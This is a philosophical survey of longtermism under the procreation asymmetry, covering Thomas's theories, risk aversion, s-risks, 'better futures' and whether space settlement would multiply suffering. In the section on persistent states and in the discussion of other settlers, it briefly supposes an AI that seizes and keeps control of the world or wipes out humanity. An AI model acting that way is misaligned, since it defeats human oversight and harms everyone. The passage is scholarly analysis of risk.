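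The path from Equal to Unequal has a strength of 30, while the path back, through Alone, has a strength of 5, so Unequal beats Equal. The other comparisons are ties at 5, so Alone and Unequal are both permissible. Thomas covers these cyclic choices and the hard theories more fully in the 2019 working paper than in the version later published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*.

Beatpath also avoids a wrong verdict that the Harm Minimization View gives even when the pairwise comparisons don't form a circle. In an example from Jacob Ross, the options are Adam alone at 10, Adam and Eve both at 20, or Adam at −200 and Eve at 100. The second option is clearly best, and minimising harm favours it over either of the others when only those two are available. But when all three are available, giving Eve 20 counts as harming her by 80, since she could have had 100. Leaving Adam alone harms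 him by only 10, so the view requires that option.

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, call this the problem of improvable life avoidance. They find that four recent theories, including Thomas's, seem to deal with it adequately, but argue that those theories have other problems that are just as severe.

### A future with 10^20 lives

The far future makes the differences between these theories much larger. Leaving aside the people alive now, suppose survival would lead to 10^20 future lives, 99% of them at 10 and 1% at −50.

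| | Number of lives | Welfare each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives | 9.9 × 10^19 | 10 | 9.9 × 10^20 |
| Bad lives | 10^18 | −50 | −5 × 10^19 |

Survival causes 5 × 10^19 units of harm and extinction causes none, so the Harm Minimization View requires extinction. But average welfare is positive, at 9.4, so survival is permissible under the Group-Level Asymmetry. All four of Thomas's theories also permit survival, and they permit extinction as well. At these welfare levels, survival would become wrong only if more than one in six lives were bad.

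Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the 10^20 people will have an average welfare of 10, and a 10% chance that their average will be −100. The expected welfare of each life is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the expected total is −10^20. All four theories forbid creating these people, even though their lives would very probably go well on average. This holds even if the two possible futures would contain entirely different people.

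Total utilitarians would also choose extinction here. They disagree with Thomas's theories when the expected total is positive, because they then require survival, while his theories only permit it. The break-even point is a one-in-eleven chance of the bad future, or about 9.1%. A future with a 9% chance of disaster would be permissible and one with a 10% chance would be forbidden. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so we may be unable to use the theories to judge a future close to the break-even point.

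The interests of people now alive can change the first verdict but not the second. Suppose extinction would cost each of eight billion people 100 units of welfare, or 8 × 10^11 in total. In the risky future, the expected loss of 10^20 is 125 million times as large. Survival would be permissible only if each living person had more than twelve billion units at stake. So under the asymmetry, enormous numbers of future people can still outweigh the present generation if their prospects are bad enough.

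In the future where 1% of lives are bad, the narrow, hard theory and both wide theories now require survival, because the good future lives cancel the bad ones and leave only the 8 × 10^11 units at stake for the living. The narrow, soft theory instead adds the interests of the living to the bad future lives first. The total is still about −5 × 10^19, which the good future lives then bring up to zero, so this theory would permit letting all eight billion people die. If every future life were good, it would require saving them, as the other three theories would. Thomas finds the narrow, soft theory the most theoretically natural of the four, but these results are a strong reason to prefer one of the others.

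The hard theories also have an awkward implication. In Holtug's example, the last people on Earth would be equally happy with or without children. If having children would instead make them even slightly less happy overall, the hard theories imply that it would be wrong for them to continue the human race, however good the future would be.

### Preventing extinction or improving the future

Thomas ends his paper with a choice between three policies. A great future contains 10^20 lives, all well worth living. A drab future contains just as many, but they are barely worth living on average, and some are bad.

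- **Status quo.** A great future is very likely, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future.
- **Prevent extinction.** A great future replaces the possible extinction, at some cost to people now alive.
- **Improve the future.** A great future replaces the possible drab one, at the same cost.

He assumes that the drab future would contain entirely different people from the great one that would replace it. He also assumes that the expected badness of its bad lives is greater than the loss to the living. Total utilitarians would reject the status quo and find the other two policies equally good.

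| Theory | Status quo or prevent extinction | Status quo or improve the future | Prevent extinction or improve the future | Permissible when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either | Improve | Either | Prevent or improve |
| Narrow, hard | Status quo | Improve | Either | Improve |
| Wide, hard | Status quo | Improve | Improve | Improve |
| Wide, soft | Either | Improve | Either | Prevent or improve |

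None of the four theories requires anyone to prevent extinction, as expected given the asymmetry. Thomas finds it more surprising that all four rule out the status quo. Even the most permissive theory requires people alive today to make sacrifices for the far future, because doing so would prevent bad lives.

That result depends partly on how the narrow, hard theory lets good lives offset bad ones. Thomas compares the good lives in one option with those in the other, and lets only the surplus offset bad lives. One could instead let the good lives in each future offset the bad lives there. There would then be no objection to the drab future, and the theory would require the status quo. Thomas tentatively rejects this alternative because of a smaller case, a choice between creating Abel with welfare 5 and creating both Eve with welfare 5 and Cain with welfare −1. Creating Cain seems wrong when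 there is an equally good option without him.

The example also assumes that preventing extinction makes people now alive worse off on balance. If it made them better off on balance, because extinction would kill them, all four theories would favour preventing it over the status quo.

### Should we be averse to risk?

Thomas's formulas use ordinary expected values, but many people think it reasonable to give extra weight to the worst possibilities. Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that this can greatly change how someone evaluates humanity's survival, even if they count happy lives in full. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability p of doing at least that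 well, rather than by p itself. With moderate risk aversion, this function might be p to the power of 1.5, which greatly reduces the weight of unlikely good outcomes.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 3 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
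| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 15 in 100 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but after the adjustment it has only about a fifth as much weight. The value of humanity's prospects therefore falls from roughly 10^14 to below zero. On these figures, a moderately risk-averse total utilitarian should give money to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity rather than to one that prevents extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend this, and says he doesn't know what to conclude. At this level of risk aversion, the result reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable.

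Risk aversion would also matter to people who accept the asymmetry. On Thomas's theories, good future lives can make survival permissible only by offsetting bad ones, so the less weight happy futures get, the less suffering it takes to make survival wrong. But Pettigrew's method doesn't fit Thomas's principles, which imply that a 1% chance that everyone will be miserable is no worse than the certainty that 1% of people will be. Someone averse to risks about total welfare thinks the 1% chance is worse, and so has to reject personwise supervenience. Thomas's framework allows another kind of caution, which gives extra weight to the worst that could happen to each individual. By his theorem, this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the worst off in a population.

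Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse themselves should choose as if they were. He imagines the leader of a group of eight roped climbers deciding whether to press on. Three would rather turn back than risk serious injury, and he thinks she should turn back for their sake, although the other five want to continue. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so he thinks we should be cautious when we choose for them.

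In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok can each have 5 units of welfare, or we can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. Both are risk-averse and would rather have the 5. But the toss guarantees a total of 11 rather than 10, so a method that applies their risk aversion to total welfare favours the toss, against the wishes of both.

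Respecting their attitudes would mean applying them to each person's prospects. Mogensen argues that this doesn't work when it is uncertain who will exist, because somebody who might never exist has no welfare level in some outcomes. Considering only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the far future. He also tests a rule that assesses each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists. In his example, adding an extra person, Csaba, whose life is slightly worth living, in one of three states lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.55, although nobody else's welfare changes.

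This convincingly answers the argument about the climbers. But it doesn't affect someone who is averse to risk on their own account and cares about total future welfare rather than what future people would choose for themselves.

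## What should longtermists aim for if extra happy lives do not count?

If extra happy lives add no value, the huge number of people who could live in the far future may no longer seem to make it so important. Kieran Setiya drew roughly this conclusion in the *Boston Review* in 2022, arguing that we should care about improving the lives of people who will exist anyway, and about anyone who will end up worse off, but "not about the number of good lives there will be".

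Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that the asymmetry is not enough to avoid longtermism. It does rule out the principle that adding enough people with good lives can make up for any loss to people alive now, even if the new lives are barely worth living. But longtermists can rely on a second principle, which doesn't involve any extra people: large enough gains to people in the distant future can make up for losses to people today, at least if the future people would otherwise be very badly off. Steele thinks that questioning this principle would be like questioning Peter Singer's claim that we should rescue a child from a pond if it takes only a small sacrifice. So if Setiya cares about how well future people will live, he also has to show that we can't do much about it.

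### Futures that will be large either way

Most of what people do today has effects that fade or that later generations will undo, which is an obvious reason to think we can't influence the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition that the world would be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it got there. If the world may soon enter one of several such states, and we can make a better one more likely, the effects of doing so won't fade.

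Like extinction, some kinds of survival are persistent states. An artificial intelligence far more capable than humans might take control of the world and keep it. Or a dictator might use such a system to conquer the world, then leave the system in charge with his goals built in. In both cases the ruler would have reasons to gather resources, settle space and keep a large workforce, perhaps of conscious digital minds, so these futures needn't have fewer inhabitants than a free and happy one. Greaves and MacAskill's argument needs only a difference in how well those inhabitants live. It doesn't depend on whether extra lives have value, because there will be about as many lives either way. Nor does it require the future to be good on balance, since making a terrible civilisation less terrible is still an improvement.

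In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and guessed that a billion dollars, carefully spent, would reduce that chance by at least 1% of its value. At the low end of both estimates, each $100 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If there will be 10^14 future people, they count this as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on malaria nets.

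Someone who accepts the asymmetry can't count the 100 as lives saved. But if the catastrophe would leave the population just as large, in expectation 100 people will live in the better future rather than the worse one. That is 4,000 times as many people as the nets save, so the change would be worth more even if it did each of them only a thousandth as much good as saving a life. The weak point is the guess about what a billion dollars can achieve, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence.

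### Different people in each future

Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate that March, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, on whether it is better to reduce the risk of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who accepts the asymmetry, argued for improving the future. He said that preventing extinction would save the billions of people now alive, but that our descendants could be far more numerous, and if they are going to exist, it matters that their lives go well.

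MacAskill asked whom this would benefit, since the people in the improved future will not be those who would have lived in the worse one (the non-identity problem). He added that we can benefit aliens, for example by leaving them our resources, because our actions today don't affect which aliens will exist. St Jules agreed that we would hardly benefit anyone in the narrow sense, but said that wide views and asymmetric views still give us reasons to act.

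Suppose that two possible futures are equally large and have no inhabitants in common.

| Choice | Strictest narrow view | Narrow view with the asymmetry | Wide view with the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 80, or everyone at 20 | Neither is better | Neither is better | 80 is better |
| Everyone at 20, or everyone at −50 | Neither is better | 20 is better | 20 is better |

On the strictest narrow view, we can rank two outcomes only if exactly the same people exist in both. Greaves and MacAskill call such views implausible for this reason. In the second row, the view implies that a world of misery is no worse than a pleasant one just because different people live there, which hardly anyone can believe. Adding the asymmetry solves this problem, since people at −50 have a complaint. So every asymmetric view in the table supports preventing bad lives, but only the wide view also supports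 making good lives better.

Even the case for preventing bad lives is less secure when the number of people changes. In the debate, Mogensen compared four outcomes, A to D, in an example he thinks he owes to Thomas.

| Person | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels. C and D contain the same people and have the same total, so if we judge by totals, D is as good as C and therefore as good as B. (Mogensen mistakenly says D has more welfare than C, but the argument only needs a tie.) If B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D only adds a good life to A, and adding a good life is supposed to be neutral. So B is not better than A, and preventing a miserable life is no improvement if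 two people with good lives also come into existence.

Mogensen calls this result absurd and concludes that good lives are not neutral. The result is awkward for longtermists who accept the asymmetry about value, because few real projects would prevent bad lives without changing the number of good ones. Greaves and MacAskill's argument avoids the difficulty only to the extent that the futures being compared are about the same size.

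The claim about duty does better here, because all four of Thomas's theories require choosing B when A and B are the only options. They can require this because they don't rank all four outcomes on a single scale. Mogensen finds the asymmetry much more plausible as a theory of what people ought to do.

### From better lives to preventing the worst

On a wide view, the asymmetry doesn't by itself make suffering the main concern. Suppose 99% of people will have a welfare of 80 and 1% will have a welfare of −50. Replacing the miserable 1% with people at 80 would raise average welfare by 1.3 points. Raising everyone else's welfare by about 1.3 points would do as much good and might be easier. Baumann is right to say only that the asymmetry and longtermism together "could" imply a focus on s-risks.

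Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about very good futures. These labels depend partly on the facts. For example, a view that gives happiness and suffering equal weight will be downside-focused if suffering turns out to be much easier to prevent than happiness is to create.

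Gloor is confident that views on which creating well-off beings is not particularly valuable are largely downside-focused, and he includes asymmetric person-affecting views among them. That seems right for views on which happiness can't compensate for suffering. It also seems right for narrow views, on which nothing about good future lives gives anyone a reason to act. It is less obvious for wide views, which need a further reason to prioritize preventing the worst outcomes. Gloor's reason is that these outcomes could be much worse than anything that exists today.

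### Four possible futures

Gloor compares four futures, all of which last equally long.

| Future | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Earth stays as it is, with poverty, disease, factory farms, and wild animals that mostly die young |
| Astronomical suffering | A vast population spread through space, 90% with medium-intensity suffering and 10% with strong or unbearable suffering, and little or no happiness |
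| Small paradise | No suffering and great happiness for everyone, on Earth only |
| Astronomical paradise | The same, across as many galaxies as possible |

He supposes that the first two each have a 10% chance of happening. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise. Another would turn some of the futures with astronomical suffering into business as usual. To compare the projects, we can assign one unit of suffering to business as usual and a million to astronomical suffering. This ratio is cautious, since in Greaves and MacAskill's table even the Solar System holds a billion times as many lives per century as the Earth.

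| Project | Expected suffering prevented |
|---|---|
| Turn all business-as-usual futures into paradise | 0.1 units |
| Turn all astronomical-suffering futures into business as usual | About 100,000 units |
| Lower the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9% | About 10,000 units |

So lowering the probability of the worst case by one percentage point prevents about 100,000 times as much suffering as making every business-as-usual future perfect. It would still prevent more if the worst case were only twelve times as bad as business as usual.

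Gloor uses the 10% figures to simplify the comparison and doesn't offer them as forecasts. He thinks business as usual is unlikely to last for very long periods and futures as bad as his worst case are very rare. He expects most futures with a lot of suffering to also contain some happiness, perhaps a great deal. He roughly estimates that a nearly ideal future in space is forty times less likely than the wide range of spacefaring futures with much less happiness.

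That makes mixed futures especially important. Gloor describes a "flawed paradise" in which most people are very happy but, say, 1% live in constant misery.

| Kind of view | Where the flawed paradise ranks |
|---|---|
| Upside-focused | Close to astronomical paradise |
| Weakly downside-focused | About level with business as usual |
| Strongly downside-focused | Well on the way to astronomical suffering |

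The last ranking reflects how many people would suffer in each future. If the flawed paradise contains 10^20 people, 10^18 of them are miserable, which is more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. In a future of astronomical suffering of the same size, 10^19 people would suffer strongly or unbearably. So the flawed paradise has about a tenth as many people in severe suffering as Gloor's worst case, and on a non-offsetting view, the happiness of everyone else doesn't make up for their suffering.

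People who hold an offsetting version of the asymmetry don't fit neatly into the table. They think the happy 99% cancel the miserable 1%, so the flawed paradise is neither better nor worse than an empty world, but it is worse than a flawless paradise of the same size. They therefore have a strong reason to fix the flaw, but not to prevent the whole future. Gloor thinks almost everyone should agree on fixing it, because removing whatever makes the 1% miserable is good on virtually any view, while preventing all the happy lives along with the miserable ones appeals only to the few who care mainly about suffering.

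### Is the worst case the right target?

Someone who only wants to reduce future suffering might still work on less dramatic problems than s-risks, such as disease, factory farming or wild animal suffering, which could all continue for centuries. To prefer working on s-risks, they would have to accept what Baumann calls the worst-case focus, the claim that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce suffering in the long run.

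The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide gives another reason, besides scale, to focus on the worst outcomes: ordinary suffering may disappear without our help. Health and reported life satisfaction have been improving, and cultivated meat may end the demand for farmed animals. If future people can and will deal with familiar problems, it is more urgent to prevent a terrible state that they couldn't escape. This argument is stronger for human disease than for wild animal suffering, since the guide says it is uncertain whether future people will choose to help wild animals.

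Focusing on worst cases also assumes that much of the expected suffering comes from a few causes that people can influence now. The guide compares this to mental health. If most mental illness had a single root cause, it would make sense to work on that cause, but if there are many causes, it may be better to treat each illness individually.

The most familiar objection to focusing on s-risks is that they are improbable. Baumann finds it hard to argue that they are so improbable that their scale doesn't matter. But he thinks it is unclear how much future suffering lies in the worst cases and how much in average or moderately bad ones. A future that is a hundredth as bad as the worst case but a thousand times as likely accounts for ten times as much expected suffering. Since Gloor expects mixed futures to be far more common than hellish ones, this is a good reason not to concentrate only on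 the extremes. It isn't a reason to ignore s-risks, because they include flawed paradises as well as hellish futures.

The lack of feedback seems to me a more serious problem than low probability.

Nobody will ever learn whether a project begun today prevented an s-risk, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets can count how many children die. Baumann adds that if a vast number of later people also shape the future, each person alive today has less influence over it, perhaps by enough to cancel out the astronomical stakes, unless our generation is in an unusually powerful position.

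Some of the people who know efforts to reduce s-risks best have lost confidence in them. Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, explaining that he had come to think we are "clueless about the sign" of these efforts, meaning that we can't tell whether the efforts will lower or raise total suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The Center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, conceded that the low likelihood of s-risks makes it hard to find robust ways to reduce them, but decided to continue. Taylor left that August because she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities (Taylor, 2025, *Summer Update 2025*).

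These departures are some evidence against the work, since the people who left had every reason to want it to succeed, but they don't show that it is useless. Clifton's worry also applies more widely. He thinks it plausible that we are equally clueless about how to increase total welfare, and he isn't sure that work on animal welfare, which he now prefers, escapes the problem. But the problem is worse for s-risks because the probabilities are low. If a project lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a billion, a tiny unforeseen side effect could easily outweigh the benefit.

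*On the prospects of longtermism* gives another reason to expect such side effects. It grants MacAskill's point that people sometimes benefit others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. However, it argues that accidental effects are more likely to be harmful, because harming is easier than benefiting. This supports pessimism about the future, and so a concern with s-risks, but anyone trying to reduce those risks should also worry about causing harm by accident.

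Baumann endorses a moderate focus on s-risks. He suggests aiming for a better civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that this leads to better outcomes later, or saving money until clearer opportunities arise. Given how little anyone can check, this seems wiser than putting all resources into preventing one imagined catastrophe.

### Making good futures better

People with symmetric views have also become more interested in the quality of the future. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that we survive by the value of the future if we do.

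Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, which is worth 2% of the best future. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would have an 80% chance of adding 90% of the best future's value, which is worth 72%. On these figures, improving the future is worth 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival, though the essay acknowledges that it may be harder.

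Someone who accepts the asymmetry can agree that the quality of the future matters more than survival, but will measure that quality differently. Forethought's series describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people, with minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. The series argues that this future could still miss nearly all the value available, partly because a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times better. Under the strict asymmetry, the absence of those extra people is no loss, and the common-sense utopia is close to the best anyone could hope for.

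In the 2025 debate, MacAskill considered a similar utopia confined to the Solar System and noted that we could affect about 10^22 stars. If value grows in proportion to size, a guaranteed utopia there would be worse than a gamble that would almost certainly end in extinction but had a slightly better than one in 10^22 chance of creating an ideal society around every star. He called that "wild" and said it seemed to him the most problematic issue for classical utilitarianism. The strict asymmetry gives nobody a reason to take the gamble, though he had in mind a different solution, in which a future's value has an upper limit.

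The two camps agree about many other flaws. Both consider it terrible if future societies treat digital minds as property and make them suffer. If those minds are merely less happy than they could have been, symmetric and wide asymmetric views count that as a loss, but narrow asymmetric views don't.

MacAskill suspects that creating better futures should generally take priority over reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. To allow for moral uncertainty, he would give bad things such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of good things. But he expects missed opportunities for good to be much more common than the creation of bad things, and he cites Clifton's doubts as evidence that s-risks are hard to reduce. Anyone who accepts the strict asymmetry should reject much of the argument about missed opportunities, because on that view failing to create happy people is not a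 loss. The difficulty of reducing s-risks would still be a reason not to prioritize them.

Tyler John, another participant in the debate, tends to give s-risks low priority because he expects suffering to account for a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy. This is reassuring only to someone who weighs suffering against happiness, because a small part of an enormous future can still contain more misery than all of history, as the flawed paradise shows. John was less sure about the extremes, where maximising pleasure struck him as "meh" and maximising suffering as awful.

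The value of both kinds of work also depends on whether their effects will last. Mogensen said in the debate that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. If no lock-in is coming, a total utilitarian can still improve the far future by working to prevent extinction. Someone who gives extra happy lives no weight doesn't have that reason to prevent it, and might do better to help the people and animals who will be alive in the next hundred years.

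## Would survival and space settlement increase expected suffering?

Whether someone who accepts the asymmetry should welcome humanity's survival depends partly on whether our descendants would cause more suffering than they prevent. On a non-offsetting view, little else matters except the harm extinction would do to people alive now, whereas on an offsetting view the amount of happiness matters too.

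The answer mostly depends on space settlement, which Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, takes to mean self-sustaining colonies, eventually including some beyond the Solar System. If humanity stayed on Earth, its survival might even reduce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that people have steadily reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats, which is a benefit if most of those animals have bad lives. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all future beings to live in futures where people or their successors settle space.

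### How settlement could multiply suffering

As far as anyone knows, all the suffering in the universe is on Earth. If people settle a million similar planets and the proportion of bad lives stays the same, there will be about a million times as many bad lives. Settlement could also raise the proportion.

Space settlement may increase the number of wild animals. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik describes how people could terraform planets to make them habitable for Earth's plants and animals, send microbes to lifeless worlds where animals might later evolve, or simulate nature on computers, perhaps in enough detail for the simulated animals to have feelings. He expects many of these animals to suffer enormously from predation, disease and early death, as they do on Earth.

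People could cause this suffering without being cruel. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) presents seeding other planets with microbes as a way to protect life, which it assumes is valuable in itself. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World‐Creation* (2022) notes that the people who send the microbes are unlikely to see the results. They could easily launch such a mission without thinking about animals that might evolve a billion years later. *Animals and Longtermism* argues that longtermists should pay more attention to how the far future could be very bad for animals.

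Space settlement could also spread animal farming. *Factory farming in a cosmic future* reports an estimate by Yip Fai Tse that people living throughout the Solar System could farm and slaughter as many as 10^27 vertebrates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink or end, but they acknowledge that meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years.

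Future societies might also create conscious digital minds as workers, research subjects or characters in games. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, expects there to be many small, strange minds without political power. If so, the welfare of the people in charge will be a poor measure of how well the future is going.

Distance would make abuses hard to stop. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a government on Earth couldn't respond quickly to a cruel regime there. The groups that expanded fastest would claim the most territory, however they treated their workers. Rival powers might go to war, or threaten to torture simulated people unless an opponent gave up resources. Anthis notes that a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, and that potential targets could commit in advance to ignoring it. If settlers used probes that build copies of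 themselves, there might be no way to recall them. A practice that was normal when the probes left could then spread through the galaxy long after people at home had come to regret it.

*The nutshell kings* (2022), a defence of space settlement, objects that worries about suffering risks rest on negative utilitarianism, which people with other moral views needn't accept. Many moral views can indeed accept some suffering for the sake of a flourishing future. But what settlement would cause is a factual matter, and people who aren't negative utilitarians can also think that bad lives count against a future. *The nutshell kings* also calls it hypocritical to worry about wars in the distant future when people already have weapons that could make the Earth uninhabitable. This comparison doesn't help much, since today's weapons can't create miserable populations around other stars.

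### Would future people care?

In their 2018 case for survival, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first suppose that the future is a larger version of the present, and they get no clear answer about whether it would be good on balance. For every human, there are three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, some 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and ten billion insects and spiders. In their model, the future is good on balance if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number.

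Suppose an insect has a millionth as many neurons as a human. A billion insects then count for as much as a thousand people if we weight by neuron count, but as much as a million people if we weight by its square root. The choice of weighting could easily change the verdict for someone with an offsetting view. On a non-offsetting view, a larger version of the present is worse with either weighting.

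Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future people will want. Those people could share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about unrelated things, or want the exact opposite of what we want. The exact opposite seems unlikely because there are so many possible values. So if future people deliberately create vast numbers of minds in bliss or agony, they will probably choose bliss far more often. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space would be bad in expectation only on relatively strongly suffering-focused views.

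Most of this argument fails under the strict asymmetry. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain in a note that they believe the good futures will contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, not necessarily that most futures will be good. Under the asymmetry, that extra happiness counts for nothing. The remaining claim is that people will seldom cause suffering on purpose. But a great deal of suffering is a by-product of something else, as when farmers keep hens in cages without intending to hurt them.

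One part of the argument still holds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that people who cared even a little about their digital workers could avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity. This would matter on any asymmetric view and is the best reason for optimism in their essay, but it depends on people recognizing which of their tools can suffer.

In a 2021 reply, Anthony DiGiovanni defends views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering, rather than the procreation asymmetry itself. One of his reasons is that total utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, a world of wonderfully happy people with no suffering is worse than a world with a huge population in agony, provided that the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

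DiGiovanni agrees that future people will probably be better informed than we are, but he doubts that this will make the future good. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to grow enormously, and digital minds are even stranger to us than farm animals. He also expects the values that spread most successfully to favour creating more life, so our descendants could live up to widely shared ideals and still cause immense suffering.

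DiGiovanni has a separate argument for people who give happiness some weight. Many longtermists think that a very good future needs many things at once, so pleasure without things such as freedom or real relationships would be worth little. But intense pain is terrible on its own. If these longtermists are right, futures that go somewhat wrong may contain a lot of suffering and little of value.

Anthis lists the decline of violence, disease and poverty as evidence for optimism, but notes that most of this progress has benefited a narrow range of beings. He gave each argument for and against expansion a rough score and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time and weakly positive 30% of the time, though he warns readers not to take these numbers very seriously. He counts happy lives in full, so his doubts about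 expansion don't depend on the asymmetry.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions whether anyone can extend such trends over millions of years. It cites Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts, in which experts did little better than chance at predicting events five years ahead. If we know nothing about the far future, the paper argues, we should think it equally likely to be good or bad on balance, so its expected value is zero.

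This result doesn't hold on non-offsetting views. When a very good future and an equally bad one are equally likely, the expected value of survival on such a view is negative, because the suffering in both futures counts against survival and happiness doesn't count in its favour. On Thomas's theories, the expected total is zero, so survival is permissible.

### Could later generations decide not to settle space?

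People who are unsure about settlement might prefer to leave the decision to wiser descendants. If humanity survives, our descendants can still decide against settling space, but if it dies out, nobody can decide to settle it later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value and think it is real but small. To refuse for moral reasons, future people would need good values and a good understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to give up large economic gains and coordinate well enough that no single group set off on its own.

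Societies that could do all this would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers for someone who cares mainly about suffering.

| | Indifferent agents in control | Caring agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement goes ahead | −100 | −10 |
| Caring agents may refuse to settle | −100 | 0 |

If the two kinds of agents are equally likely to be in control, the option to refuse raises the average only from −55 to −50. Gloor makes the same criticism in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, arguing that most expected suffering comes from futures in which compassionate people have lost control. Anthis adds that survival can also remove options, since a civilization spread across many stars cannot be shut down.

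### If humans don't settle space, will others?

Human extinction might not leave space empty. Another species could evolve on Earth and develop technology within the next few hundred million years, or aliens could settle the regions that humans would have reached. An AI that wiped out humanity might also settle space, so this argument concerns other causes of extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our considered values to overlap more with those of our descendants than with those of another species. If that is right, people who are pessimistic about human settlement should be even more pessimistic about settlement by another species, and extinction will look less attractive to them.

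If p is the probability that others settle space after human extinction, DiGiovanni calculates that human survival would reduce expected suffering only if those others would cause more than 1/p times as much suffering as humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that p is 30%, which makes the threshold about 3.3. The threshold is higher if the others arrive millions of years later and reach fewer galaxies. DiGiovanni sees no strong evidence that aliens would be that much worse. Humans have extended moral concern well beyond their own tribes, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

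More recent work treats other civilizations as much more important. In *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources*, Riché estimates that other civilizations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources our descendants would otherwise use. The estimate relies on the disputed view that people deciding how to act should also consider what their exact copies elsewhere will do.

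If these civilizations caused as much suffering as humans would with the same resources, human extinction would prevent only 16% of the suffering that human settlement would cause. If they caused 20% more, extinction would slightly increase suffering. Riché gives preliminary reasons to expect different civilizations to produce similar amounts of value, which would make extinction less important on nearly every view. But human settlers could also come into conflict with these civilizations.

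### Rescuing beings who already suffer

Gloor distinguishes the suffering a civilization causes from the suffering it fails to prevent. If there are miserable beings elsewhere in the universe, a caring humanity might rescue them, while human extinction would leave them as they are. Gloor doesn't expect the chance of such a rescue to outweigh the dangers of settlement, because the observable universe looks empty and a rescue would require compassionate people to be firmly in control.

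Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, and support their view with a calculation based on what they call "wild guesses". They assume that future people will spend forty units of resources on doing good for every unit they spend on doing the opposite. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings who matter morally, and that if it does, a quarter of the resources for doing good will go to relieving suffering. On these numbers, an average of 40 × 20% × 25% = 2 units would relieve suffering for every unit that creates it, so survival would reduce suffering overall.

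If the ratio is below twenty to one, people create more suffering than they relieve. DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio should be ten to one at most, partly because well-meaning people may try to help by spreading more life. At ten to one, people create twice as much suffering as they relieve.

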